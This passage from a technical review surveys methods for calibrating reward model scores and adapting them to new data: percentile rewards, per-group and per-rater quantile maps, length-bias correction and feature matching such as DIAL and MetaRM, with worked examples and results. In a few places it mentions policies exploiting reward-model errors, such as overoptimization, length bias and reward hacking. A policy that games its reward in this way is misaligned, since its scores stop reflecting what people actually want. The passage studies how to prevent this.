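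These rewards raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and 8 percent on summarisation, compared with the best earlier method. In the test against repeated attacks, the gain was up to 5 percent. PaLM-2 M provided the gold labels and agreed with human choices about 77 percent of the time. It may share some errors with the policy and the reward model, which are both based on a smaller model from the same family.

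The team also reports that calibration makes reward models less vulnerable to misleading phrases. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then added it to the worse responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones on this test. The improvement can't come from converting scores to percentiles, because the team proved that this conversion preserves the order of responses to a prompt. It may come from how they trained the calibrated models.

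### Percentiles limit the effect of extreme scores

Percentile rewards can limit one cause of overoptimization in reinforcement learning, although they do nothing for best-of-N. If the reward is a response's percentile u, training to the optimum changes its probability by a factor of

exp(u/β) / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

For small β, this factor is at most about 1/β. With β = 0.1, a response at the top becomes 10 times as likely, however extreme its raw score. One at the 77th percentile keeps its original probability, and one at the bottom becomes about 2,200 times less likely.

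Suppose a developer instead trains on raw scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses β so that the policy moves as far from the reference policy in KL divergence as it does with the percentile reward. A response four standard deviations above average becomes about 170 times as likely. If its score is that high only because of a large reward model error, the percentile reward does much less damage. It doesn't offer this protection if bad responses fill much of the top 10 percent.

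*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) uses this known factor as a training target. For each response, it penalises the squared difference between the two sides of

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = u − β log[β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

It can therefore learn from single responses, while several similar methods need pairs. The optimal policy is close to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 corresponds to choosing the best of 11 responses.

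The table compares QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. DPO and SimPO use only which response the reward model prefers, and REBEL uses the difference between the two scores. The chat figures are win rates, adjusted for response length, on the automated benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The LeetCode figures are the average share of tests that the policy's programs passed.

| Starting model and task | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
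|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 50.6% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 49.8% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 44.4% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 26.1% |

QRPO's advantage is clear for Llama and small or absent for Mistral. Without the length adjustment, QRPO's win rate with Mistral on Magpie-Air was 46.6 percent, below SimPO's 49.9 percent.

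These results don't isolate the effect of percentiles, because QRPO also differs from the other methods in training on single responses. The percentile estimates were also very coarse. The chat experiments used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated percentile is 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. Adding reference responses steadily improved results when the reference policy generated the training responses, but made little difference when a stronger model generated them.

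### Normal quantiles within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several of the current policy's responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and raises or lowers each response's probability according to the result. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* introduces TACE, which replaces these standardized rewards with the normal quantiles described earlier. This lowers the largest possible value in a group of eight from 2.65 to 1.53, so one unusual reward has less influence.

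For answers that are simply right or wrong, the change is more modest. With one correct answer in eight, GRPO gives it 2.65 and gives each wrong answer −0.38. Normal quantiles, averaged over ties, give 1.53 and −0.22, which are the same two values multiplied by 0.58. With four correct answers, the factor is 0.77. The map therefore only changes how much each prompt counts in training, with less weight on those that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. (An appendix to the paper uses a slightly different rule for ties, under which the values don't average exactly to zero.)

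TACE also divides each response's reward among its words, giving more weight to words whose probability changes when the model sees the correct answer. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and measured its accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Best earlier method | TACE | TACE without normal quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 62.4% | 65.1% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 64.2% |
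| MathVista | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| MathVision | 47.4% | 48.8% | 52.7% | 56.6% | 50.5% |
| ZeroBench | 19.8% | 22.6% | 25.2% | 18.9% | not tested |
| WeMath | 54.1% | 56.6% | 58.0% | 45.6% | short test only |

TACE had the highest accuracy on three benchmarks, but on ZeroBench and WeMath it left the model less accurate than before training. The team suggests that rare successes or weak evidence about individual words may be responsible. They ran full tests of removing the normal quantiles only on the first three benchmarks. In a short test on 262 WeMath questions, a run without the quantiles scored 70.6 percent, compared with 74.4 to 78.6 percent for three runs with them. All four runs continued from the same late checkpoint for only 40 steps, so the test can't show whether the quantiles contributed to the drop in accuracy on the full WeMath benchmark.

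The gains are also uncertain. The team took the other methods' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. In the short WeMath test, the three runs with the quantiles differed only in their random seed, yet their scores varied by 4.2 percentage points. This spread is larger than TACE's lead over the best earlier method on any benchmark, and about the size of the drop on MMMU and MathVista from removing the normal quantiles.

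### What percentile rewards discard

Converting scores to percentiles within each prompt removes the arbitrary constant that pairwise training leaves in each prompt's scores, but it also removes real differences in quality between prompts. Suppose responses to an easy question have true qualities between 8 and 9 out of 10, and responses to a hard one range from 1 to 5. The best response to each question gets a percentile of 1 and the worst gets 0. A developer who filters the combined responses by percentile would keep the best response to the hard question, which has a quality of 5, and discard the worst response to the easy one, which has a quality of 8.

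Percentiles also discard the size of the differences within a prompt. If eight responses score between 2.00 and 2.01, the best and the worst are as far apart in percentile as they would be with scores between −5 and 5. When the responses are almost equally good, the ranking may be mostly noise, but the policy still trains on it as strongly as it would if the differences were large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a similar problem.

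With raw rewards, the optimal policy moves furthest from the reference policy on prompts whose responses differ most in score. Balashankar and colleagues prove that with percentile rewards and continuous scores, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference depends only on β and the transformation. With β = 0.1 and no transformation, the divergence is 1.3 on every prompt, including those where there is almost nothing to gain.

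A policy's average percentile reward rises as its raw scores improve if its responses are ranked against those of a fixed reference policy, until they outscore the whole reference sample. But if the responses are ranked only against each other, the average stays the same however much they improve, so a developer has to keep the raw scores to track progress.

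## Does mapping scores by group or feature remove the remaining errors?

A single quantile map gives every response with the same score the same corrected value, so it can't fix a judge that overrates code and underrates letters. A developer can instead let the map depend on a feature z of the response:

g(s, z) = F_human⁻¹(F_judge(s | z) | z).

Here F_judge(s | z) is the share of judge scores at or below s among labelled responses with feature z, and F_human⁻¹(p | z) is the human rating at percentile p among the same responses. The feature could be the task, the language, the rater, the response length, or a neural network's hidden state, which is the list of numbers it computes to represent its input.

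### Two groups with opposite errors

Suppose half the responses are code and half are letters, and people give both groups the same average rating. Within each group, the judge's scores and the human ratings are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and have a correlation of 0.7. The judge then adds half a point to code and subtracts half a point from letters.

| Correction | Mean squared error | Code–letter pairs in the right order | Pairs within a group in the right order |
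|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 68% | 75% |
| One map for all responses | 0.75 | 68% | 75% |
| One map per group | 0.60 | 75% | 75% |

The uncorrected error is the squared offset, 0.25, plus the error within each group, 2 − 2(0.7) = 0.60. A single map reduces the error slightly because the two offsets make the pooled scores too spread out, and the map narrows them. Separate maps remove the offsets. They also put more code–letter pairs in the right order, which no single increasing map can do.

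Each group's map is still increasing, so it preserves the order of scores within the group. The error there stays at 0.60, and a quarter of the pairs remain in the wrong order. If the judge overrates Python and underrates Rust, that error also remains until the developer splits the code group by language.

These gains depend on human ratings for both groups. Without them, a developer could only map both groups onto the same reference, which would erase any real difference in quality between them, just as percentile rewards erase differences between prompts.

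### What extra maps cost

With 200 labels and one map, each cumulative share has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Dividing the labels evenly among ten groups, each with its own map, raises that maximum to 11 points.

Even a simple offset can require too many labels to estimate. In the example, the judge's errors within a group have a variance of 0.6, so an offset estimated from n labelled responses adds 0.6/n to the squared error. Correcting an offset of size d removes d², so the correction reduces the error overall only if n is above 0.6/d². That means 3 labels for an offset of half a point, but more than 60 for a tenth of a point.

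The number of groups also grows quickly. Five tasks, four languages and three lengths make 60 combinations, and new data may contain one that has no labels. Using another group's map for it can increase the error. For example, if the judge rates poems half a point too low and the map for code lowers scores by half a point, applying that map to poems leaves their scores a full point too low.

### One map per rater

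Raters are a hard case, since each person may have given only a handful of ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for differences in how people use a scale from 0 to 100. Some give high ratings to everything, and some spread their ratings more widely than others. The model for rater j is

rating = α_j · score + β_j + noise.

An ordinary regression gives each rater a slope and an offset. Raj then pulls both towards the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage. For the slope, the formula is

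α_shrunk = ω · α_fitted + (1 − ω) · α_population, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's fitted slope. Suppose the population slope is 10 and τ² is 4. For a rater with 6 ratings and a V of 12, ω is 0.25, so a fitted slope of 14 becomes 11. With 72 similar ratings, V falls to 1 and ω rises to 0.8, so the same fitted slope becomes 13.2.

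Raj tested this on PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings by people from 75 countries, using 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. The scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out ratings.

| Correction | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
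| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from having separate lines, mainly from their offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 percent, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 percent. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The method thus mainly learns whether someone tends to give high or low ratings. Like other increasing maps, it didn't change how often the reward model picked the response a rater preferred (68.34 percent of the time).

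Shrinkage is most useful when labels are scarce. It was worse than the single line with about 3 ratings per rater but beat it once there were 5, whereas unshrunk lines needed 20. Overall, it helped 71.9 percent of raters and hurt 28.1 percent. Shrinkage moves the lines for raters with few ratings furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters if they also have the least data.

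The method was less reliable when the groups were prompts instead of people. On HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, it reduced the error by 42 percent for a reward model built on Phi-3, but more than doubled it for models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the reward models on verbosity instead, the method reduced the error on coherence by about 42 percent for all of them. This kind of correction therefore needs testing on each reward model.

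### Conditioning on the hidden state

A developer may not know which groups matter, so *Distributional Process Reward Models* uses the reward model's hidden state as the feature. A process reward model scores a solution after each step, estimating the chance that the finished solution will be correct. These scores tend to be too high.

A language model wrote several solutions to each of 500 maths problems. The team cut each solution off after every step and had the model finish each partial solution eight times. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success, so three correct endings out of eight give 0.375. Each partial solution yields a training triple of score r, hidden state h and success rate p̃.

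From these triples, the team trained a map T(r, h). A small network first compresses the hidden state, which has thousands of dimensions. A second network computes a function that is convex in r, and T is its slope. The slope of a convex function never falls, so T preserves the order of scores that share a hidden state, though it can reorder scores with different hidden states. In one dimension, an optimal transport map is also a quantile function, so T gives any percentile of the predicted success rate for a given hidden state. The team chose the training checkpoint at which the share of validation outcomes below each predicted percentile came closest to that percentile.

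Their comparison method, quantile regression, predicts 11 fixed percentiles separately, so its value for a higher percentile can be less than its value for a lower one. The table shows expected calibration error, averaged here over the six language models that wrote the solutions. AIME is a harder mathematics competition that the team kept out of training. The MATH-500 figures include problems used for training.

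| Reward model | Problems | Uncorrected | Conditional map | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH-500 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME 2024–25 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH-500 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ReasonEval-7B | AIME 2024–25 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | AIME 2024–25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

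For the Qwen reward model, the conditional map halved the average error on AIME to 0.32, which is still large. The error fell most, from 0.57 to 0.09, on solutions by Llama-3.2-1B. That model solves almost no AIME problems, so any correction that predicts values near zero does well. On solutions by two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the error stayed at about 0.4, and quantile regression did almost as well as the conditional map.

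The comparison also gives the conditional map an advantage. The team scored it on its average prediction but scored quantile regression on its median. If 60 percent of similar solutions have no chance of success and the rest have a 90 percent chance, the average is 0.36 and the median is 0, and the average gives the lower calibration error. Quantile regression also used a single linear layer, so some of the difference may come from the conditional map's larger networks.

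With Math-Shepherd, the map worsened calibration on AIME, where the error on solutions by the two R1 models rose from 0.22 to about 0.55. ReasonEval's error on solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B also rose, from 0.10 to 0.20 on MATH-500 and from 0.59 to 0.67 on AIME. The team limits its claim to reward models that already rank solutions reliably, because the map can't supply a signal that the reward model lacks.

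But a weak signal doesn't fully explain the Math-Shepherd result. Even with uninformative scores, a map could predict the average success rate, which would be well calibrated on similar problems. For the two R1 models, the error on MATH-500 fell slightly. The map may have been fitted to these models' usual success on MATH problems and therefore predicted similar success on AIME, where they usually fail.

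### Deciding how many solutions to sample

Success probabilities also tell a developer how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

A 90 percent chance of at least one correct solution takes 4 attempts when each attempt has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and 22 when that probability is 0.1. If the reward model gives 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, sampling stops after 4 attempts, with only a 34 percent chance of having produced a correct solution.

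The conditional map predicts a distribution for p, and the team averages the chance of at least one success over that distribution. This matters when p is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55. If the team used only the average p, 0.30, they would calculate that a 90 percent chance of success takes 7 attempts. Averaging the chance of success over both values gives 32.

When the team used uncorrected scores, raising C from 0.5 to 0.999 hardly changed the number of attempts, and accuracy stayed flat. With the conditional map, the number of attempts varied widely and accuracy rose with it. On MATH-500, two of the stronger language models came close to their best accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum 64 attempts. Accuracy would also rise if every problem got the same, larger number of attempts, so the comparison with raw scores doesn't establish how much of the gain comes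 from giving hard problems more attempts. The team still picked the final solution by its uncorrected score, so the map changed only the number of candidates.

### Groups that a hidden state leaves out

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, so errors in one group can't cancel out errors in another. In an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), predictions of whether a response contains a made-up claim would have to be right on average for medical questions as well as for all questions together.

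*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to LLM judges that compare two answers, and shows when a correction based on a representation such as a hidden state also fixes groups that weren't specified. Let λ be the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the representation can't predict, and φ the typical size of the part of group membership that it can't predict. One part of the group's remaining bias is at most λφ divided by the group's share of the data. This part is zero if the representation fully predicts either the error or group membership.

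Suppose people prefer the first answer 70 percent of the time in half of the pairs and 30 percent of the time in the other half, while the judge always predicts 50 percent. The judge is perfectly calibrated on the pool. If the representation contains no information about which half a pair belongs to, λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.2. The judge's actual error in each half is also 0.2, and no correction based on that representation can reduce it.

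Adding group membership as an explicit input removes this part of the bias. The remaining guarantee is weaker for rare groups. For a judge that always gives 50 percent, it allows an error five times as large for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data as for one that makes up 25 percent. On five human preference datasets, the team reports better predictions and smaller calibration errors for both named and unnamed groups.

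### Subtracting the effect of length

Many reward models give longer responses higher scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects this without human labels. It treats a score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, then estimates the bias from the average score at each length.

The method estimates that average with local regression. For each response, it takes the responses closest in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line through their scores. It then repeats the fit with less weight on scores far from the line. The line's value at the response's own length is the estimated bias, which is subtracted from the response's score. Suppose responses of 500 characters average 1.0 and responses of 2,000 characters average 2.2. A 500-character response's score of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and a 2,000-character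 response's score of 2.0 becomes −0.2, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, local regression on length raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 percentage points, and the largest drop for any model was about 1 point. Applying a fixed length penalty before the regression increased the gain to 3.11 points, while the penalty alone gave a little over 2. Regression on the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length gave a gain of 1.86 points.

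The method assumes that true quality has the same average at every length. Suppose instead that quality rises by a per unit of length L and that the reward model adds a bias of b per unit. Scores then rise by a + b per unit, and the method subtracts all of it. The length-dependent error changes from bL to −aL, so the correction helps only if the bias is larger than the real effect.

Some doubt the assumption on practical grounds. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough answers higher and sometimes ask for long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues on two methods that remove length bias during training. Both methods reduced overall accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

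Results on RewardBench can't settle the question, because the shorter answer is correct 60 percent of the time, which favors methods that lower the scores of longer answers. Huang, Qiu and colleagues also tried subtracting γ times the estimated bias. In the simple model above, the length error vanishes when γ = b/(a + b), which is above 1 if the bias is positive and longer answers are slightly worse. The average gain on RewardBench was largest at γ = 1.4 and almost as large for values from 1.1 to 1.5.

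A more revealing test used eight reward models to rank 184 language models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Local regression improved agreement with the August 2024 ranking for six of the eight reward models. For the other two, the rank correlation fell from 0.905 to 0.882 and from 0.868 to 0.822, though the correction improved their agreement with a version of the ranking that adjusts the votes for length.

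The team also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for Direct Preference Optimization. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.8 to 51.4 percent for Llama-3-8B with one of the reward models, and shortened the average response from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The win rate is adjusted for length, which favours the method. The average on eight other benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 61.9 percent, but the model had scored 62.7 percent before any of this training.

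A developer with human ratings can avoid the assumption by fitting a correction that takes both score and length as inputs, which keeps as much of the length effect as the ratings support. But a length correction may not work on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) corrected reward models with a length probe, a small model fitted to predict length-related scores, and tested it on the unfamiliar responses of RewardBench 2. After correction, the rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model and did not change significantly for two others.

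### Measuring how far a conditional map can stretch

Privacy researchers can estimate the error that results when new data lie outside the range of the old data. Privacy auditors test whether a model leaks its training data by comparing its scores on training examples with its scores on unseen examples. If the unseen examples come from a different source, the comparison exaggerates the leak. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) predict the scores that unseen examples from the same source as the training data would have received.

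One version of the method finds each unseen example's percentile among examples with a similar representation. It then draws a representation from the training data and takes the score at the same percentile for that representation. This works if examples with the same representation have the same distribution of scores in both sources, and if the available examples cover all the representations in the training data.

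Neither condition is certain to hold, so Yang and colleagues measure how the error grows with distance. They sort the unseen examples by how closely they resemble the training data, fit the map on the least similar ones, and predict the already known scores of the most similar ones. They repeat this for different distances to get a curve of error against distance, then subtract the error it predicts for the real distance.

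In a test with strongly brightened images, the uncorrected audit gave a lower bound of 1.51 on the leak, compared with 0.76 when the examples were properly matched. The corrected audit gave 0.42, which understates the leak, but that is the safer error for a lower bound. With research papers written three years apart, the corrected audit gave 1.39 and the matched one gave 1.49.

A developer can run the same check on a map for reward model scores by fitting it on the labelled responses that least resemble the new data and testing it on those that most resemble it. To rely on the resulting estimate, the developer must assume, as Yang and colleagues do, that the real shift does no more damage than an equally large shift within the old data.

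## Does matching internal features across domains help?

A developer who has English preference data but only unlabelled Korean responses can't fit a separate map for Korean. One alternative is to retrain the reward model so that its internal features have the same distribution in both languages. These features are the last hidden state, from which the network computes the score. Training combines the usual preference loss on labelled English pairs with a second loss, which needs no labels and makes the features of English and Korean responses hard to tell apart. The developer hopes that good Korean responses will end up with features close to those of good English ones.

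Matching internal features is marginal matching applied one step before the output. Identical feature distributions produce identical score distributions, so the method can erase a real improvement, just as quantile mapping can. But unlike a quantile map, retraining can change which of two responses ranks higher, so it can fix ranking errors or create new ones.

### A critic that measures the gap

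Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, call their version DIAL. They add two outputs to Gemma-2b, a small language model. One computes the reward. The other, called the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features. The features have 2,048 dimensions, so there is no single order to sort them in, and the critic relies on an equivalent definition:

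W = max over f of [average of f on source − average of f on target],

where f can change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For the five deployment scores and five source scores in the quantile mapping example, f(z) = −z gives −0.4 + 2.2, the same 1.8 points that sorting gave.

Training alternates between two steps. The critic adjusts f to widen the difference between the averages, with a penalty that keeps the slope of f close to one. The language model then adjusts the features to narrow that difference while reducing the preference loss on the source pairs.

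### Results on four kinds of new data

The table compares DIAL with reward models trained only on source labels or only on target labels. The first three rows give accuracy on pairs, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers on Reddit | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
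| Reddit posts rewritten formally | Original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| Ten safety examples | The rest of the same dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments | Full student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did about as well on translations as training on target labels did. When Wu and Choudhury plotted the features for legal advice in Korean, the preferred Korean answers clustered with the preferred English ones. Translation suits the method because it usually doesn't change which answer is preferable.

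The safety test involves no distribution shift, because the ten examples come from the same distribution as the target. It shows that unlabelled data can help when labels are scarce. On the essays, a simpler method that added a text-generation loss on source responses reached 0.562 without target data.

DIAL also helped when the source data allowed a misleading shortcut. In this test, reward models had to pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained on lists of four fruits and one other food can succeed by learning to pick whatever is not a fruit, which does not help on a list of snacks. DIAL did better than source training alone in all 20 combinations of source and target categories, with an average accuracy of 55.9 percent compared with 31.8 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent.

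Developers can use the same idea within one dataset. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts responses into bins by length and penalises differences between the bins' feature distributions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses an adversary to keep misleading cues out of the features that determine the reward. On mathematical reasoning, this reduced the standard deviation of average reward across length bins from 0.14 to 0.03. Penalising feature differences between length bins can remove real differences in quality, as can correcting scores for length.

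### Following the policy during training

In reinforcement learning, the target distribution shifts as the policy changes. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL under this shift on XSTest, a set of prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They trained a policy for 20 epochs with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. After each epoch, they sampled one response to each prompt and matched the reward model's features on these responses to its features on the original preference data. They based the gold labels on XSTest's classification of each prompt as one to answer or refuse, and on a Llama model's judgment of whether the policy had complied.

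Across three seeds, policies trained with the updated reward model improved faster than those trained with a fixed one, and did better on held-out prompts. But the updated model also received further preference training, and the comparison has no run with only that training, so some of the gain may come from it rather than from matching.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, also adapt a reward model to the policy's current responses without new labels, but they don't match features. They observed that after PPO, the reward model gave nearly equal scores to most pairs of responses to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, tries to spread those scores out again. For k responses to a prompt, it measures their spread by

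J = (2/k²) Σ sigmoid(|r_i − r_j|),

summed over all pairs. A pair adds more to the sum the further apart its two scores are. Each training step first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that increases J. It then computes the gradient of the preference loss on the original pairs at that point, and applies this gradient to the parameters from before the move. This favours parameters for which widening the gaps between new responses also reduces the loss on the old pairs.

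DIAL makes the new responses as a group resemble the old ones, whereas MetaRM widens the gaps between the new responses' scores. MetaRM's objective J uses the absolute difference between scores, so it rises by the same amount whichever response scores higher. If the reward model prefers the worse response, widening the gap makes the error larger. Small gaps may also be correct, since PPO tends to make a policy's responses more alike.

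The team ran several rounds of adaptation and PPO on Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 compared each round's policy with the model from before reinforcement learning. On helpfulness, the policy won 39 percent of comparisons after the first round, 62 after the second, 73 after the third and 67 after the fourth. With 100 prompts, the final drop could be due to chance, but win rates on harmlessness and summarisation also fell in the last round.

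The best round beat ordinary PPO on helpfulness in 65 percent of comparisons and lost in 5 percent. But this compares the best of several rounds with a single PPO result, so the extra rounds may explain part of the lead. Dou and colleagues tested the reward model's accuracy only on the original kind of preference data, where it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model, so the evidence that it ranked the new responses better is indirect.

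### Perfectly matched features with swapped labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the features match completely across domains but the predictions fail. Here are four points from it, with "good" and "bad" as the labels. The transformation adds 1 to every source position and subtracts 1 from every target position.

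| Response | Original position | Position after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Source, bad | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Source, good | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Target, good | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Target, bad | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Before matching, the rule "good if between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies all four responses correctly. After matching, both domains occupy the same two positions but with opposite labels. A response at 0.8, for example, is good in the source and bad in the target. Any rule that classifies every source response correctly therefore misclassifies every target response. In the full example, where the points fill intervals, the error rates in the two domains add up to 1 for any rule applied after matching.

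Replacing each target position x with 2 − x would have worked, putting the good target response at 0.8 and the bad one at 0.2. The source loss and the distance between the distributions are the same for both transformations, so minimizing them does not favor the right one. Choosing between the transformations requires target labels or a further assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on target error with three terms: the source error, the distance between the two feature distributions, and how much the correct label for the same features differs between the domains. Feature matching reduces only the first two, and in the example the third is as large as it can be.

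The guarantee that Wu and Choudhury give for DIAL has no such third term:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W,

where K is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. They assume that one true reward function covers both domains, but this isn't enough. Suppose K is 1 and every target response lies 0.01 from a source response, but people have the opposite preference between the two target responses. If the reward model puts the preferred source response 4 points ahead, its source error is about 0.018 and its target error is about 0.98. The bound allows only 0.023. One reward function can produce this if it changes sharply between nearby responses. The proof treats the error as a smooth function of the two responses, but the error jumps when the preference between them reverses.

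Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two domains. Length would be label-flipping if the source raters preferred detailed answers and the target users preferred brief ones. Their remedy requires labels from several source domains. It first finds invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same in all of those domains, then matches the remaining features jointly with them. In the table, an invariant feature would occur with position 0.8 in the source and 0.2 in the target, so the joint distributions would not match and training would rule out the swap.

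### When the share of good responses differs

Zhao and colleagues show that matching also forces errors when the two domains contain different shares of good responses. They measure differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d, behaves like a distance. If ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target, and d_labels is at least d_features, then

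ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_labels − d_features)².

The proof goes from the source labels to the target labels by way of the model's predictions:

d_labels ≤ √ε_S + d_features + √ε_T.

The first and last terms limit how far the predictions are from the labels in each domain. Predictions computed from the features can't differ more than the features do, so the middle term limits how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Subtracting d_features, squaring, and using (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b) gives the bound.

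Suppose half of the source responses and 90 percent of the target responses are good. Then d_labels² is 0.147, and with perfectly matched features the source and target error rates must add up to at least 0.073. Simple counting gives a much stronger bound, because a model with perfectly matched features must call the same share of responses good in both domains. If it is perfect on the source, that share is 50 percent, so it wrongly rejects at least 40 of every 100 target responses.

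These errors come from judging single responses against a fixed threshold. The ranking could still be perfect, with the bad 10 percent of target responses below all the good ones. Unequal shares are therefore a more certain problem for filtering than for best-of-N sampling, although the critic's loss does not favour the right ranking.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern when they matched features between sets of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising.

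### When matching is likely to work

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, identify a condition that limits a model's error in a new domain. Good responses must have the same feature distribution in both domains, and so must bad responses. The source and target error rates then sum to at most twice the source error rate on the label the model predicts less accurately. For example, if a model misclassifies 5 percent of good source responses and 3 percent of bad ones, the sum is at most 10 percent. When the share of good responses differs between domains, the researchers first reweight the source data to match the target's estimated shares, then match the features.

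The largest test of these methods covers classifiers, not reward models. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data. The methods often did better than training on source data alone when label proportions stayed similar, but most did worse when the proportions changed severely. Rebalancing the training data and adjusting the final predictions to the estimated target proportions often recovered 2 to 10 points of accuracy. On the text data in the benchmark, which consists of online comments labelled for toxicity, the best method overall was source-only training with adjusted predictions, which doesn't match features.

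Each preference pair contains one chosen and one rejected response. If the unlabelled target data include both responses from every pair, exactly half the responses in each domain are preferred, and the lower bound drops to zero. But the labels are also evenly split in the example with swapped labels, so balance alone doesn't prevent that failure.

Wu and Choudhury list a full swap among DIAL's limitations. In their example, the source lists contain fruits with one vegetable and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit. Training could match fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit", which picks a wrong answer from every target list. They suggest using more varied target data to protect against this. DIAL's experiments don't test a full swap. In the food test, the odd item could come from any of four other categories, so only about a quarter of the lists had this form.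 DIAL raised accuracy from 64.9 to 71.4 percent when going from fruits to vegetables. The translation and rewriting tests keep each pair's original preference, so they can't show what happens when preferences reverse.

The PPO experiment comes closer to testing unequal shares. It used one response per prompt, so nothing kept the share of good responses at one half, which should have risen as the policy improved. The policy still did better with DIAL, perhaps because PPO can tolerate an error that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally. Wu and Choudhury report the policy's performance but not the reward model's accuracy on the policy's later responses, which would show whether matching had started to cause errors.

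## How does importance weighting fit a reward model to new data?

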